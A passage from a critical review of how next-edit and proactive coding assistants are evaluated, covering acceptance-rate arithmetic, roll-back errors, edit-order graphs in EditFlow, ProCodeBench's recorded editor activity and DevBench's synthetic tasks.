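More than 20,000 developers at Ant Group use NES, and Chen and colleagues report an "effective" acceptance rate of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for edit locations. The exact-match rate on the test is 27.7%, so users seem to accept many good edits that the test counts as wrong.

The gap arises because Chen and colleagues multiplied the share of suggestions that users accepted by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion. Dividing the adjusted figures by 1.84 gives actual acceptance rates of about 23.6% for edits and 28.0% for places. The adjusted figure for edits is the number of accepted lines per suggestion, about 0.43, and it would pass 100% if users accepted more than 54% of suggestions. Chen and colleagues argue that raw rates are unfair to NES because it makes suggestions unasked, while other tools wait for a description from the user.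 That is a good reason not to compare raw rates between tools, but counting lines doesn't correct for that difference.

Even the 23.6% isn't comparable with the 27.7%. Exact match is measured on test cases where the programmer made an edit, and the tool is told where. Acceptance is measured on every suggestion shown, including those that appeared when the programmer didn't want one, but it leaves out the times when the tool suggested nothing. A user may also accept an edit that differs from what they would have typed, or dismiss one that they were going to make a minute later.

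Chen and colleagues don't report how often users accepted edits that exact match would reject, which would require measuring acceptance and exact match on the same suggestions. But users turned down or ignored about three quarters of the suggested edits, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain the low exact-match score.

### Undoing what the programmer has just done

An unwanted suggestion can do more harm than a missing one. In the half-revised `has_close_elements`, an assistant that followed the docstring would have restored `return True`. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) measures this error directly. Its model marks which parts of the code to keep, delete or replace in several places at once, whereas most models write the new code from left to right.

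Their test set has five parts. Each case includes the recent edits, the current file and the range of lines the model may change. The table gives percentages for ByteDance's previous model, the best version of its new one, and Mercury-Coder, from another company. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Part | Cases | Previous model | Diff Diffusion | Mercury-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act: makes the right edit when one is needed | 122 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 32.0 |
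| Stay: leaves the code alone when no edit is needed | 278 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 54.3 |
| Multi-line: completes a change across several lines | 19 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 36.8 |
| Roll-back: wrongly undoes the user's last change | 200 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 52.5 |
| Delete: removes valid code | 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 19.5 |

Mercury-Coder undid the user's last change in 105 of 200 cases. Exact match would penalise each of these errors no more than a misplaced comma. The comparison favours ByteDance's models, which were trained on similar examples, but an error rate above 50% would be serious in any editor.

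Stay, Roll-back and Delete all favour a model that does nothing, so their results mean little without the Act results. Diff Diffusion's five-point lead on Multi-line amounts to one case out of 19, and its lead on Act to five cases out of 122. The test set is internal to ByteDance, and the paper doesn't specify whether an answer on Act has to match the programmer's edit exactly.

Xu and colleagues then compared the two ByteDance models in use by randomly assigning users to one or the other. Acceptance was 23.8% for the previous model and 24.0% for the new one, so the new model's small lead on Act didn't noticeably raise it. But accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%, and the typical response time fell from 116 to 70.8 milliseconds, so speed may have mattered more than the quality of the edits.

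### Edits that spread across a project

All the tests so far concern changes within one file or a short range of lines, but a change to one function can require changes in many files. Microsoft treats such distant edits as a separate task for Copilot, and its tests belong with the evidence from deployed assistants. An academic system called TRACE handles distant edits in two ways. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with an example from a database project. A programmer adds a parameter to a function called `renewWithCapacity`, so two calls to it, one in another file, need an extra value.

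A language model could search the whole project for those calls, but this is slow, and the model may pick a function with a similar name. The editor already has a tool that lists every use of a function. TRACE uses a small model to detect when the last edit needs such a tool, and uses a neural search otherwise. The tool finds the two calls, and another model generates the edit for each. Of 38,000 commits, 53.6% contained at least one group of edits that editor tools could connect.

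To test TRACE, Liu and colleagues replayed 500 commits with a simulated programmer:

1. The program applies the first change that Git lists.
2. TRACE proposes places for the next edit. A place counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with any of the commit's remaining changes.
3. TRACE writes the edit, and the program compares it with the real one.
4. The program applies the real edit, whatever TRACE wrote, and repeats the process until the commit is complete.

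The paper calculates an "acceptance rate" from this replay, without people judging the suggestions. A suggestion counts as accepted if its location is correct and its text gets the maximum BLEU score, so the measure is close to exact match. TRACE's first suggestion met this standard in 25.71% of cases, compared with 24.22% for the commercial editor Cursor. The abstract describes TRACE's rate as 6.15% higher, which is a relative increase equal to a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

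TRACE also receives the commit message, tidied up by a language model, as a description of the change. The replay supplies history, code and something close to an instruction (H, C, U), which is rare among these tests. But programmers usually write a commit message after finishing the work, so it may describe the result better than a request written beforehand would. Liu and colleagues don't report results with either the message or the history removed, so it's unclear from the replay whether TRACE needed both.

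Their user study involved 24 computer science students in three groups of eight, and each group used a different tool. Everyone received a detailed description of the task, the first edit and a set of tests. The table shows the average time in minutes.

| Task | TRACE | CoEdPilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight edits in five files | 3.7 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| Nine edits in two files | 9.7 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
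| Five edits in one file | 4.9 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

The students with TRACE were fastest when the edits were spread over several files, and those with Cursor were fastest within one file. The large gap on the first task is probably real, but the smaller gaps are uncertain because the groups were small and the paper used a statistical test meant for paired measurements, even though each group had different people. The study used Cursor version 0.46, which is now old.

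Video recordings also showed that over 92% of the students came to trust their tool during the warm-up, after a few correct suggestions. They then checked later suggestions less carefully, and when a test failed they took a long time to go back over what they had accepted. Programming experience made no apparent difference. A high acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect misplaced trust.

### Commits lose the order of edits

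Testing next-edit prediction requires the order of edits, which a commit doesn't record. Wei and colleagues assumed that programmers edit each file from top to bottom, as did Lu and colleagues. This makes the last change in a file always the lowest one, so a model can learn to look further down. Liu and colleagues trained *CoEdPilot* on edits in random order, and when they tested how it wrote an edit, they treated all the other changes in the commit as earlier edits. The model could therefore receive a change that the programmer had made afterwards. Commits also omit anything the programmer typed and then removed before saving, such as the deleted loop in the APEval example.

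Tests mined from commits may put edits in the wrong order, but this often does little harm because many edits can be predicted from each other. If a programmer changes a function's parameters and a call to it, a model can infer either change from the other. Order matters more when the inference works in only one direction. Liu and colleagues point out that a new call to a library function implies that the file needs an import, but a new import doesn't reveal which call will follow. Edit logs such as those behind Overwatch and NES record the actual order, though few companies publish them. EditFlow instead tries to reconstruct the order from commits.

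### Several next edits can be right

After changing `return True` to `return a, b`, a programmer might next correct the last line or update the docstring. Both edits belong to the same change, but a test that accepts only the recorded one marks the other as wrong.

Some of the tests allow for this. Zhang and colleagues accepted a prediction that matched any later version of the file, and the TRACE replay accepts any change that remains in the commit. Neither test accepts the same edit written differently, though an LLM judge can.

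Exact match can rank models unfairly because it underrates some more than others. In Lu and colleagues' results, a model that makes one edit at a time scored higher on exact match than a model that more often found the programmer's edit.

### Predictable edits make an easier test

Only about 2% of the commits behind Lu and colleagues' training data passed the filters, and people then picked the benchmark's commits for quality. Real editing includes long changes, deletions and switches to unrelated work. According to Gupta and colleagues, C3PO's filter excludes edits that need text not already in the code or the earlier edits, so it would have left out their import example. A version of Diff Diffusion scored 81.3% on C3PO, while the best version scored 50.0% on Act. The exclusion probably explains part of the gap, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

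Filtering removes unrelated edits, which nobody could predict from the history and which would lower every model's score without measuring its ability. The better solution is to keep those cases and count making no suggestion as the right answer, as Chen and colleagues did for NES. But a language model decided which edits were unpredictable, and it may have been wrong about some.

The mix of cases also has to resemble real use. Suppose that NES always makes a suggestion when the next edit is predictable, and that only exact matches count as correct. It wrongly suggests an edit in 13.7% of the other cases. If q is the share of moments at which the next edit is predictable, the share of its suggestions that are correct is

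0.277q / (q + 0.137(1 − q))

For the same model, this is 24% when q is one half, as in the test set, and 12% when q is one tenth. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report the value of q for programmers at work.

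## Whether a suggestion comes at the right moment: replaying the order of edits

The TRACE replay by Liu and colleagues accepted any of a commit's remaining changes, so an assistant could do well by proposing the last edit of a long change straight after the first, before the programmer had reached the code in between. Largely the same team later took up this problem in *EditFlow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a correct edit at the wrong time breaks the programmer's concentration, and they cite a trial by the evaluator METR in which developers worked 19% slower with AI tools. To measure timing, they had to establish which edits follow naturally from which, information that a commit doesn't record.

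### An order built from pairs of edits

The basic unit is the hunk, a run of changed lines in one file. It consists of the file, the first and last line, the old text and the new text. Any two hunks a and b from the same commit are related in one of four ways.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a ≺ b | Making a naturally leads to b | a cuts a block of code and b pastes it elsewhere |
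| a ≻ b | Making b naturally leads to a | a pastes the block and b cuts it |
| a ∼ b | Either leads to the other | a deletes a parameter from a function and b deletes the matching value from a call |
| a ⊥ b | No apparent connection | a corrects a spelling mistake and b adds an unrelated function |

The relations describe what the programmer would think of next, which can differ from what the program needs. A call to a function that doesn't exist yet causes an error, but many programmers write the call first, so adding the call and adding the function get the symbol ∼. Liu and colleagues call these relations a partial order, but they aren't transitive, as a partial order must be. Even if a leads to b and b leads to c, c may not be a natural step straight after a, because the programmer would have skipped b.

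The relations turn a commit into a graph, with an arrow from a to b wherever a leads to b, and arrows both ways for ∼. If M is the set of edits already made, the natural next steps are its one-hop successors:

S(M) = all hunks b outside M such that some a in M has an arrow to b

The arrow can start from any edit in M, including one made much earlier.

The paper's main example is a commit to kitty, a terminal program, that adds a parameter called `for_keep_focus` in eight hunks across four files. Hunk h3 passes the new parameter in a function call, and h1 and h2 change that function's signature and body. From h2, the change spreads along two paths, one to h4 and then to h7 and h8, the other to h5 and h6. In the paper's diagram, the arrows connecting these hunks all point both ways.

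Eight hunks can come in 8! = 40,320 orders, of which 5,040 start with h3. Once the programmer has made h3, seven hunks remain, but only h1 and h2 follow naturally. Under the arrows just described, h2 has to come before the five hunks that depend on it, which is true of one order in six, and h4 has to come before h7 and h8, which is true of one in three. That leaves 5,040 / 18 = 280 natural orders.

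When Liu and colleagues replayed this commit, Claude Code responded to h3 by suggesting h5, which skipped the function in between. Cursor, asked after h3, h1 and h2, also suggested h5, which was a natural step by then, but it proposed undoing h2 as well.

### Inferring the arrows from finished commits

Two of the researchers labelled the pairs in 100 commits from 45 popular Python projects, first separately and then together to settle disagreements. This took about 20 minutes per commit, so for larger tests they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, label the pairs. They tuned its prompt automatically:

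1. Split the labelled training pairs into batches, have the model write a prompt from each batch, and keep the prompt that labels the most training pairs correctly.
2. Sort the training pairs into those the current prompt gets right and those it gets wrong, and make new batches that contain both kinds.
3. For each batch, have the model explain the successes and failures and rewrite the prompt.
4. Keep the best new prompt and repeat, for five rounds in all.

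The final tuned prompt was right on 87.26% of pairs (760 of 871) from commits kept out of the tuning. A prompt that the annotators wrote by hand scored 53.27%, which is a weak baseline. The 100 commits yielded 2,901 labelled pairs and 1,747 arrows. According to the tuned prompt, one-way links are rare in Python. If nearly all links are two-way, only about 874 pairs are linked, and always answering "no connection" would be right about 70% of the time. The tuned prompt still scores well above that, but a commit with eight hunks has 28 pairs, so its inferred graph would contain three or four errors on average.

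Liu and colleagues also checked the prompt against recorded edit orders for 500 commits at a large technology company. They counted a violation when the programmer moved to another edit in the same connected part of the graph and no arrow led to it from any edit already made there. This rule is on the project's website, in *Auto-tuned prompt performance on human-labelled edit order dataset*. The tuned prompt produced 30 violations and the hand-written one 121.

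This is a lenient check. The 500 commits contain 3,059 hunks and therefore 2,559 moves from one edit to the next, so even the worst prompt's 203 violations amount to only 8% of the moves. A graph in which every edit leads to every other would have no violations, and neither would a graph with no arrows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recorded order can't reveal every false arrow. They chose the measure because the path a programmer took doesn't show that other paths are wrong.

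### The simulated developer

With a graph for each commit, a program can play the part of the developer:

1. It restores the code to its state before the commit and makes a first edit, chosen at random from the hunks with the fewest arrows leading to them.
2. It gives the assistant the edits so far, the current code and the commit message. As in the TRACE replay, this amounts to history, code and something close to an instruction (H, C, U).
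3. It puts each suggested edit into one of four classes.
4. If any suggestion is a natural next step, it makes one of those edits, chosen at random. If none is, it makes a natural next edit from the commit itself.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the commit is complete.

The table defines the four classes. The examples assume that the developer has made h3, h1 and h2 in the kitty commit.

| Class | Definition | Example |
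|---|---|---|
| Keep | In the commit, not yet made, and in S(M) | h5 |
| Jump | In the commit, not yet made, but outside S(M) | h7, which should follow h4 |
| Revert | Concerns an edit already made | Undoing h2 |
| Break | Not in the commit | A change to an unrelated function |

Every suggestion falls into exactly one class. Keep and jump together are the suggestions that a replay without an order would accept.

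### Most of the counted disruptions are not about timing

Liu and colleagues ran Cursor's command-line agent and Claude Code on 50 of the hand-labelled Python commits. The figures are percentages of each assistant's suggestions.

| Class | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 28.23 | 34.16 |
| Jump | 9.84 | 7.82 |
| Revert | 6.45 | 6.79 |
| Break | 55.48 | 51.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, over 68.81% of recommendations disrupt the developer's flow. This figure is the average share of recommendations outside the "keep" category for the two assistants. Jumps, which are correct edits suggested too early, average 8.83%, or about an eighth of that share. Most of the rest are edits that the commit doesn't contain, which a replay could detect without a graph. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that these agents suggest unneeded edits than that they suggest the right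 edits too soon.

### Holding suggestions back

EditFlow is also the name of a filter between an assistant and the programmer. It uses the tuned prompt to assess how each suggestion relates to the latest edit, and shows the suggestion only if that edit leads to it. It holds the others back and may show them later.

On 25 hand-labelled commits, the filter raised Claude Code's share of "keep" suggestions from 29.55% to 46.88%. Jumps fell from 10.12% to 2.08% and breaks from 53.44% to 46.88%. Claude Code found 38.92% of the commits' edits without the filter and 36.76% with it, so the gain comes from showing fewer bad suggestions. Precision, the share of suggestions that belong to the commit, rose by an average of 66.99% in relative terms. Much of that average comes from CoEdPilot, an older academic system whose precision more than doubled. Precision rose by between 21% and 29% for Cursor and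 Claude Code.

Two of the filter's mistakes show the limits of comparing edits in pairs. In one commit, the correct next edit followed from the second-latest edit and not from the latest, so the filter never showed it, although the definition of "keep" would have allowed it. In the other, a programmer had removed the import of a class and was about to rename the class. Cursor suggested deleting the class, and the filter let this through because deletion could also plausibly follow the removal of an import. Only the programmer's intent distinguishes renaming from deletion here, and the filter compares the two edits without the description of the change.

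### The study with 32 developers

To test whether filtering saves time, Liu and colleagues recruited 32 computer science students from two universities. Their average age was 22.56, according to the project's *user study* page. Each student used one of four set-ups (Claude Code or CoEdPilot, with or without the filter), with eight students per set-up. After a warm-up, they completed three tasks taken from real commits. For each task, they received the project, a detailed description, the first edit and a set of tests, and had up to 30 minutes to make all the tests pass. The table shows the average time in minutes.

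| Task | Claude Code | With filter | CoEdPilot | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Eight edits in three files | 7.5 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 2: The kitty commit, eight edits in four files | 12.4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| 3: Fourteen similar edits in two files | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The paper reports that the students finished 25.11% faster with the filter, which is close to the average of the six time savings in the table (8% to 50%). The savings on task 2 are convincing (p = 0.0004 for both assistants), and with CoEdPilot, every student who had the filter finished faster than every student who didn't. CoEdPilot's saving on task 1 has a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons, and the other three p-values are about 0.2. The evidence for a real saving therefore comes mainly from task 2, whose commit is the one Liu and colleagues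 used to illustrate the problem.

They had expected little effect on task 3, because its edits are so alike that almost any order is natural. They attribute the large effect on task 2 partly to three functions with similar names, which led both assistants to suggest changes to the wrong one. One student without the filter spent about 60% of the editing time debugging. But filtering out changes to the wrong function would save time even if order had no effect on programmers. To separate the two explanations, the study would need another group, with a filter that removed only the edits missing from the commit and left the jumps in place.

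### What counts as a natural order

The researchers who designed the measure labelled the edits themselves, without asking the programmers who wrote the commits. They acknowledge that some subjectivity is inevitable. They mention checking agreement between annotators but don't report the rate, so it's hard to tell how close the model's 87.26% is to what a second person would achieve.

The tuned prompt also defines "natural" narrowly. Two edits count as linked only if the changed lines refer to exactly the same symbol, such as a function or parameter, or repeat the same substitution. A shared purpose isn't enough, and changes to documentation generally count as unconnected to changes in code. In the half-revised `has_close_elements`, a model that followed these rules literally would count both the correction of the last line and the docstring update as jumps, because it would not link either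 one to the new `return a, b`.

A commit with two unconnected parts causes a similar problem. When the programmer has finished one part, S(M) is empty, so even a correct suggestion to start on the other part is a jump by definition.

The larger test of 500 commits may also be circular. The same model and prompt drew the graphs and ran the filter, so the filter could have scored well by agreeing with itself. In response, Liu and colleagues point to the 25 hand-labelled commits, where the improvement was similar, and to precision, which doesn't depend on the graph. This is good evidence that the filter helps, but it doesn't establish that jumps bother programmers, because a jump counts as correct in the precision score.

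### Useful edits outside the commit

"Break" is the largest class and the least certain, because it treats the commit as a complete list of the edits the programmer could have wanted. An assistant that noticed a real bug in a neighbouring function, or proposed a missing test, would get the same mark as one that invented a function. Because a hunk includes its new text, the definition taken literally also excludes a correct edit written differently from the one in the commit. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*, had already described research on version-control data as "incomplete and imprecise". Liu and colleagues discuss several threats to their results, but not this one. Nobody knows whether 5% or 40% of the "break" suggestions were useful, but they could estimate the share by having programmers judge a sample.

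### Whole-task tools scored on single steps

Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent can read the project, edit files and run commands to carry out a whole request. In the larger replay, Claude Code took about 45 seconds per query and Cursor's agent about 65. An editor's next-edit suggestions have to appear in a fraction of a second, so the Cursor figures don't measure the suggestions Cursor shows while someone types.

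The scoring also penalises such tools for completing the whole change. If an agent responds to h3 by returning all seven remaining kitty edits correctly, it scores only 29%, because two are "keep" and five are "jump", even though a programmer who had asked for the whole change would want all seven. This penalty can explain only part of the low "keep" shares, however, since jumps made up less than a tenth of the two agents' suggestions. Comparisons of the same tool with and without the filter are fairer, because the mismatch affects both results.

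### The moment within the work

The simulated developer asks for a suggestion as soon as each edit is complete, so the replay measures only where the suggestion falls in the order of edits. In an editor, the suggestion also has to come at a good moment. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month study by Al Awad and colleagues in which delaying suggestions raised acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%.

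In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers for five working days as they used an assistant that offered help with code quality unprompted. Developers took up 52% of the 155 offers that came just after a commit. Of the 39 offers that came after they had declined an AI edit, they took up 31% and dismissed 62%. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers after a commit proposed a review, while those after a declined edit proposed an alternative. EditFlow's replay stops when the commit is finished, so it does not cover the point at which offers were best received.

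## Tests built from recorded editor activity: inferring what a developer wants

EditFlow's graphs contain only edits, but developers also read code, select it, run commands and study error messages, often before they change anything. ProCodeBench, a benchmark from May 2026, uses recordings of all this activity to test whether a model can work out what a developer wants. The recordings come from industrial projects and are too sensitive to publish. Microsoft's DevBench avoids the privacy problem by using synthetic code, while Cursor's maker keeps its benchmark, CursorBench, private.

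### What an editor can record

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, collected the data for ProCodeBench with a VS Code extension that records eight kinds of operation and the time of each.

| Operation | What the extension saves |
|---|---|
| Edit | The file, the inserted and deleted text, and the surrounding code |
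| Copy or paste | The text |
| Switch views | The file and the code visible on the screen |
| Move the cursor or select | The position or selected text, and the surrounding code |
| Run a terminal command | The command, its output, its duration and its exit code, which shows whether it succeeded |
| Debug | The output of the debugging session |
| Accept a completion | The accepted text and its location |
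| Ask a coding agent | The request |

Edits and accepted completions make up the edit history (H), and requests to an agent are instructions (U). The other operations show where the developer has been looking and what happened when the code ran. For example, a record of edits alone would not show that a developer ran a program, got an error about `rate`, and opened the file that contains `total`.

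Recorded editor activity is easy to overinterpret. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out that the time a developer spends viewing code doesn't show why they read it or whether they understood it.

### From a new decorator to the next task

In each ProCodeBench task, the model receives a series of operations and has to describe the developer's intent in a sentence. One example involves a decorator, which in Python is a wrapper that changes how a function behaves. This decorator calls a function again if it fails, and is meant for functions that request data from an outside service through its API. The developer's steps are:

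1. Copy a note about handling API errors and retrying, which also lists two groups of files to review.
2. Open `utils.py`.
3. Define a decorator called `retry_with_backoff` there.
4. Open `alpha_vantage_common.py`, which contains functions that call an API.
5. Add `import time` to that file.
6. Go back to `utils.py` to look at the decorator.
7. Return to `alpha_vantage_common.py`.

The expected answer is that the developer wants to apply the new decorator to the API functions across the project's data modules. The edits show that the decorator exists but that no function uses it yet, and the file switches suggest where it will go. The copied note also states most of the goal, which makes it close to an instruction, although the developer didn't address it to the assistant.

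### Turning three days of work into stated intents

Li and colleagues paid 1,246 experienced industry developers to keep the extension running for three consecutive days while they worked on their own projects. A third of them did backend work and 23% frontend work. The rest were full-stack developers, algorithm engineers or database developers. The extension recorded about 4.63 million operations, or roughly 1,200 per person per day.

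Nothing in such a recording marks where one intent ends and the next begins, so the researchers added labels in three steps:

1. A language model reads 50 consecutive operations at a time. It identifies the intents, marks where each one starts and ends, and describes it in words.
2. A filter keeps the intents that involved substantial edits or a request to an AI assistant. A language model then checks that the operations fit together and match the description.
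3. Two experts correct the descriptions and restore good examples that the filter removed.

This produced 5,492 labelled samples, about four per developer. Li and colleagues split them by date into 3,576 for training, 1,142 for validation and 774 for testing. In their results tables they report 759 test samples, a number that fits the published percentages, but they don't explain the difference.

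A model wrote each label afterwards to explain what a developer appeared to be doing, and two experts checked it. The paper describes these labels as the developers' "real intent", but nobody asked the developers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe intent directly. If a developer planned to add retries throughout a project but was called away after the first file, the label might mention only that file. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with each other or changed a label. The developers could have checked a sample of their own labels at the end of each day, which would have given an error rate.

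The filter also limits what the benchmark covers. It would probably exclude a small change such as renaming `rate`. Every sample that passes has an intent for the model to find, so the benchmark can't measure abstention.

### Results for the 13 baselines

An LLM judge decides whether each predicted intent means the same thing as the label. Pass@1 here is the share of samples for which the judge accepts a single prediction, and no code is run. The judge has to decide how much detail matters, for example whether "add retries to this file" is equivalent to adding them in every data module. The paper doesn't name the judge or report how well its decisions matched human judgments.

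The 13 baselines are seven models that receive only the recorded operations, four methods that retrieve relevant code from the project, and two agents that search the project themselves. RepoCoder and CodeRAG retrieve code by similarity, while GraphCoder and RepoGraph also follow connections such as function calls and imports. The figures are pass@1 percentages, and a dash means Li and colleagues report no result.

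| Model | Operations only | RepoCoder | CodeRAG | GraphCoder | RepoGraph | SWE-Agent | A-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.57 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.46 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.43 | 10.14 | 10.67 | 11.59 | 11.07 | 12.52 | 15.02 |
| GLM-5 | 7.77 | 9.49 | 10.01 | 11.07 | 10.54 | 14.23 | 16.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.77 | 9.88 | 10.41 | 11.86 | 11.33 | 12.52 | 15.81 |
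| GPT-5.4 | 6.59 | 10.67 | 11.46 | 14.36 | 13.57 | 32.98 | 35.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.77 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The best model identified the intent in 103 of 759 samples (13.57%) when given only the recorded operations. Allowing five guesses raised its score to 24.37%. Newer versions of most of these models have since come out, but the models' limitations may not fully explain the low scores, because some intents leave no trace before the developer acts on them. No person attempted the same test, so nobody knows what score is achievable.

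Access to the project's code helped in all 24 comparisons. Retrieval added between 1.7 and 7.8 points, and the agents added between 4.1 and 29.0. GPT-5.4 gained the most, going from 50 correct predictions to 270. Among the models tested without the project's code, Claude and Gemini did best, but the paper doesn't report how they do with it.

GPT-5.4 may be much better at searching a project than at interpreting a list of operations. But the researchers don't specify when they saved the copy of each project that the agents searched. A copy saved after the recorded operations could already contain the change the agent was supposed to predict. The agents also used tools 23 times per prediction on average, which is too slow for making suggestions while someone types.

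### What the extra recording adds

Li and colleagues ran an ablation that removed one kind of operation at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 13.57% to 4.22% without the edits and to 11.86% without the terminal commands. Removing view switches, selections, copied text or requests to an agent lowered its score by between 0.26 and 1.05 points, or two to eight samples. MiniMax-M2.5, the weakest model, did slightly better without selections, copied text or view switches, by three samples at most.

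Edits are clearly the most useful part of the recording. The other signals are harder to judge because they overlap. A developer who selects a line has usually just opened the file, so removing one of these records still leaves the other, which holds similar information. A run with edits alone would show how much the other signals add together, but the paper doesn't report one.

### The right intent and the right edit

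A model can correctly predict that the developer wants retries and still write a bad edit. It has to choose which functions get the decorator, how many times to try, and which errors justify another attempt, and ProCodeBench tests none of these decisions. If one of the functions places an order, for example, repeating it after a lost connection could place the order twice.

A model can also get the next edit right without identifying the whole intent. Adding the decorator to the first API function in the open file would be a good suggestion whether the developer planned to change one file or ten. So the model that is best at describing intents may not be the best at suggesting edits. The recordings include what the developers did next, so researchers could score intent descriptions and suggested edits on the same samples.

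### Real recordings and simulated ones

Real recordings are expensive to collect, so earlier research on unprompted assistance relied heavily on language models to simulate users. To test how realistic such data is, Li and colleagues generated a simulated recording for each real one. They gave the simulator the developer's job, experience and main technologies, and required it to produce as many operations as the real recording, drawn from the same eight kinds.

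| | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Main operations | Cursor movement and selection (about 40%), then view switching (about 13%) | Editing and navigation |
| Time between operations | Two peaks, near 0.1 seconds and at tens of seconds | One peak, around one second |
| Sequence | Frequent switches between many kinds of operation | A few common sequences, such as one edit after another |
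| Detours | Irrelevant files, repeated visits and undone edits | Very few |

In one real recording, a developer repairing a crash in a login function opens two irrelevant files, adds a check, undoes it, writes a different one, and corrects that after a test fails. In the simulated recording shown next to it, the simulated developer opens a file, adds code and a test, and runs the test. Because the two recordings involve different tasks, they can illustrate the difference between real and simulated activity but can't be used to measure it.

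The pairing controls for the developer's background and the length of the recording, but apparently not for the project or task. The way the extension logs events may also explain some of the difference in timing. One click can open a file and move the cursor, producing two records almost at once, whereas a simulator writes one action after another.

Other research supports the general finding. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded over 500 hours of ordinary computer work, mostly by students, and examined when they turned to an AI model. They measured how unevenly these moments were spaced with

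B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between interactions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. B is −1 for perfectly regular gaps, about 0 for events at random times, and close to 1 for short bursts with long pauses between them. The students' score was 0.787, which means that σ was about 8.4 times μ. A language model that decided when to interact, given the same possible times, scored 0.166, with σ only 1.4 times μ. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap from real users.

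Li and colleagues suggest that tests with simulated users overestimate how well models predict intent. Their evidence is that published scores on such tests are much higher, but those tests also use different tasks and scoring rules. They had a simulated counterpart for every real recording, so they could have tested the same models on both, but they don't report doing so.

### Training on each kind of data

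Li and colleagues also trained three small models on real recordings, simulated recordings, or simulated followed by real recordings. All scores are pass@1 percentages on the real test set.

| Training | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| Simulated | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.32 |
| Real | 5.84 | 4.93 | 3.76 |
| Simulated, then real | 7.63 | 6.52 | 5.21 |

Real recordings at least doubled every score. With simulated recordings alone, each score fell by only four or five samples, so these recordings may have had no effect.

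Training on simulated data first and then on real data gave the best results, adding a further 11 to 14 correct predictions per model. Li and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other. But the models trained on both also had more training in total. A comparison with models trained for the same extra time on real recordings would show whether the simulated data itself caused the improvement.

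Real data was better in both studies, but synthetic data was more useful on its own in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, where models had to decide whether a user wanted help at a given moment. One small model improved from 57.3% to 62.1% after training on synthetic examples, and to 74.0% after training on the same number of real ones.

### Why so few recordings are public

The agreement with the ProCodeBench volunteers doesn't permit unrestricted release of the recordings, because they may contain code belonging to the volunteers' employers. Researchers can apply for access, submit a model and receive its scores. Restricting access also helps keep the test samples out of training data, but outsiders can't check the labels for mistakes.

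Other projects have accepted different restrictions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) describes a system that collects the surrounding code only from internal users. Its developers couldn't test models trained on that code in the live product because of the risk of leaking sensitive information. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), the developer logs released in the TraceLab collection omit the prompts and the agents' output, so they don't show what the developers asked for. Tang and colleagues let participants delete any screenshot, and warn that their privacy filters may have made the data less representative.

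Editor recordings can be released openly on a small scale. p(doom)'s *crowd-code-dataset-1.0*, which anyone may use, contains anonymised recordings from 25 people over six months, including individual keystrokes, navigation and terminal use. The recording extension, *crowd-code*, has a "panic button" that removes the last few actions if something private appears. Researchers would have to add intent labels, which the recordings don't include.

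### DevBench: real usage patterns, synthetic code

Microsoft had records of more than a billion code completions, including the surrounding code and whether the user accepted, rejected or edited each suggestion. *DevBench*'s developers used these records to find out which kinds of completion cause trouble, then had language models write new examples. For privacy reasons, the benchmark contains none of the recorded code.

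The team sampled 50,000 completions, favouring those that users had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of them by situation and type of failure, and the team grouped the labels into six categories. The table gives the highest pass@1 percentage in each category.

| Category | What the model has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| API usage | Call specialised library functions correctly | 37.5 |
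| Code purpose | Infer the rules a program follows, such as when a paused subscription may resume | 55.5 |
| Code and language | Turn descriptions into code, or code into documentation | 31.5 |
| Low context | Complete code from only 10 to 20 lines | 54.2 |
| Pattern matching | Extend a pattern in the existing code | 60.4 |
| Syntax | Write complex nested structures | 51.4 |

Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) generated 2,052 candidate tasks. Automatic checks removed 89 that didn't run and 41 that closely resembled public benchmarks. Reviewers rejected another 122, most often because the code was too simple or "textbook-perfect". The remaining 1,800 tasks are split equally among six languages and the six categories.

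Each task has hidden tests, and a model's pass@1 is calculated from five answers. GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro (43.3%), Claude Opus 4.7 (40.5%), Llama 4 Maverick (35.8%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (32.6%), Mistral Medium 3.5 (32.1%), GPT-5.4 Mini (28.2%), GPT-5.4 Nano (27.1%) and Qwen3.6-27B (18.0%).

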